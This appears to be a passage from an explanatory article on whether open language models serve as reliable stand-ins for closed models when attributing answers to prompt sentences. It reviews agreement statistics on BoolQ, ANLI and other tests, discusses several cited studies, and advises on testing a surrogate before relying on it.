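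| Test | Prediction agreement | Attribution agreement | Attention agreement | Attention predicting attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| BoolQ, words | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 | 0.018 |
| ANLI, three rounds | 0.443–0.531 | 0.265–0.308 | 0.948–0.950 | 0.011–0.016 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 | 0.044 |

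The last column includes closed targets, so its first figure is 0.002 instead of 0.005. Because ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, the researchers used a generalisation of r² whose values aren't directly comparable with the others.

The order of the scores is the same on every test. Prediction agreement exceeded attribution agreement in 360 of 385 comparisons between pairs of models. However, these comparisons pool all the answers, so the effect of the right answer may also contribute to them. The ANLI figures are less certain because the APIs often omitted label probabilities (up to half of them for some models), and the researchers had to fill in a low value.

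The word-level result suggests that stand-ins are less reliable for detailed explanations. The models' answers were the same as before, but agreement on the effects of single words was less than half as high as for sentences. The drop was just as large among the open models, which give identical results every time, so API noise doesn't explain it.

Agreement also depended on the kind of change. In another test on 400 ANLI questions, the researchers rewrote the instructions instead of deleting text. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction agreement of about 0.84 under the new instructions, but their agreement on how the instructions shifted each answer was below 0.1. A surrogate that shows which evidence a model uses may therefore not show how that model reacts to new instructions.

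### Where open models did well

Other studies have found much closer matches. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, deleted sentences from the documents that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had used to answer questions. Attributions from Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.88 to 0.94 with the large model's (an r² of 0.77 to 0.88).

Two features of the test probably raised the correlation. The small models scored the large model's answer instead of producing their own, so all the attributions were for the same text. The documents also included many irrelevant paragraphs, and when only a few sentences matter, those sentences dominate the correlation.

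The BoolQ results show a similar pattern. The Meta researchers ranked prompts by how strongly Qwen 14B's answer depended on a single passage sentence. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most important sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other prompts. Some of these cases were easy, since the sentence that shared the most words with the question was GPT-4o's most important one 63% of the time in the top third. Ranking the prompts by Qwen's confidence didn't help.

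This method is practical because it needs only the open model, but it is a poor guide to mistakes that the open model doesn't share. Among the top-third prompts, a closed model and Qwen shared a top sentence in only 40–49% of cases where the closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, compared with 66–80% where both gave the same wrong answer. This is a serious limitation because auditors often want to know why a model made a mistake.

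Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, tested whether explanations of cheap models also hold for expensive ones. They used LIME to fit a linear surrogate to an open model, then measured how often the surrogate predicted the expensive model's label on altered prompts. They accepted an open model for a task only if its explanations did at least 90% as well on a sample as the expensive model's own explanations, and they used it only for prompts where both models gave the same answer. Several open models met the 90% threshold when GPT-4o was the expensive model.

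Label agreement is an easier test than attribution agreement, though. When the task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, explanations from Qwen 7B predicted GPT-4o's labels 89.3% of the time. Explanations from the smallest Qwen did so only 26.4% of the time, so reversing their labels would have matched GPT-4o's 73.6% of the time. Qwen 7B's explanations disagreed with GPT-4o about 60% less often than that crude rule would have.

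Explanations from open models were good enough for some practical purposes. The researchers used explanations to decide which examples to drop from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. The open models' explanations let them cut about 92% as much as GPT-4o's own explanations did, and more than random deletion did. This use is fairly safe because anyone can test the shortened prompt on GPT-4o itself.

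### Small models that guess at chance

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) seems to offer the strongest support for stand-ins. The study trained language models of several sizes on each of ten datasets and measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally rose and fell with those of models with 760 million, although the larger models took 175 times as much computing power to train.

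On two tasks, this held even for small models that did no better than guessing. Suppose a question has four options, and better training data raises a small model's probability for the right one from 0.15 to 0.22. The model may still choose a wrong option, leaving its accuracy unchanged, but its loss falls. If the same data also help the large model, the two models' losses move together.

The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, tracked the large ones less well on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Agreement on individual questions was also weaker for SQuAD than for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending.

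Khaddaj and colleagues studied how a change in training data affects a model's performance, whereas the BoolQ test measures which parts of a prompt affect a trained model's answer. Two models can both improve when their training data include more encyclopedia articles, yet rely on different sentences when given one. Khaddaj and colleagues also trained the small and large models on the same data, but someone studying a closed model usually doesn't know what data it was trained on. Their findings therefore give little reason to trust an open model's attributions as explanations of a closed one.

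### What to measure before carrying a finding over

An open stand-in should be tested on the kind of claim it will be used to support. A researcher who wants to say which sentences drive a closed model's answers should measure attribution agreement on the same task, with the same kind of deletion. If the claim is about single words, the test should be too. Prediction agreement can narrow the list of candidate stand-ins, preferably with a separate score for each answer class. But two models can agree closely on outputs and still rely on different inputs, just as the local linear surrogates scored equally well with different coefficients.

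But a researcher who can delete sentences from the closed model's prompts already has its attributions for those prompts and doesn't need a surrogate to explain them. Testing the surrogate is worthwhile when the researcher has many more prompts to explain. They can measure attribution agreement on a random sample and, if it is high enough, use the cheaper surrogate for the rest.

For models that reveal no probabilities, even the sample takes many queries, because the researcher would have to ask each question repeatedly and count the answers. If the model answers "true" 90% of the time, 100 answers give the log-odds a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.33. A BoolQ prompt has about eight segments to delete, so collecting 100 answers for each version would take more than 900 queries per prompt. If the model answers "true" 99.9% of the time, 100 answers will usually all be the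 same and give only a rough lower limit on the log-odds.

The other reason to use an open model is to study internal steps that can't be observed in the closed model. Low attribution agreement is a good reason to doubt that a finding carries over, because the open model responds to different evidence. High agreement is weaker support, since even a replacement model built from the target itself can produce the same outputs by different steps. The researcher can still use the proposed mechanism to predict how the closed model will respond to new prompts, and then test those predictions. For example, if an open model seems to answer by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question, the researcher can make that sentence misleading and see whether the closed model's answer changes. Testing the mechanism itself would require access to the closed model's internals.
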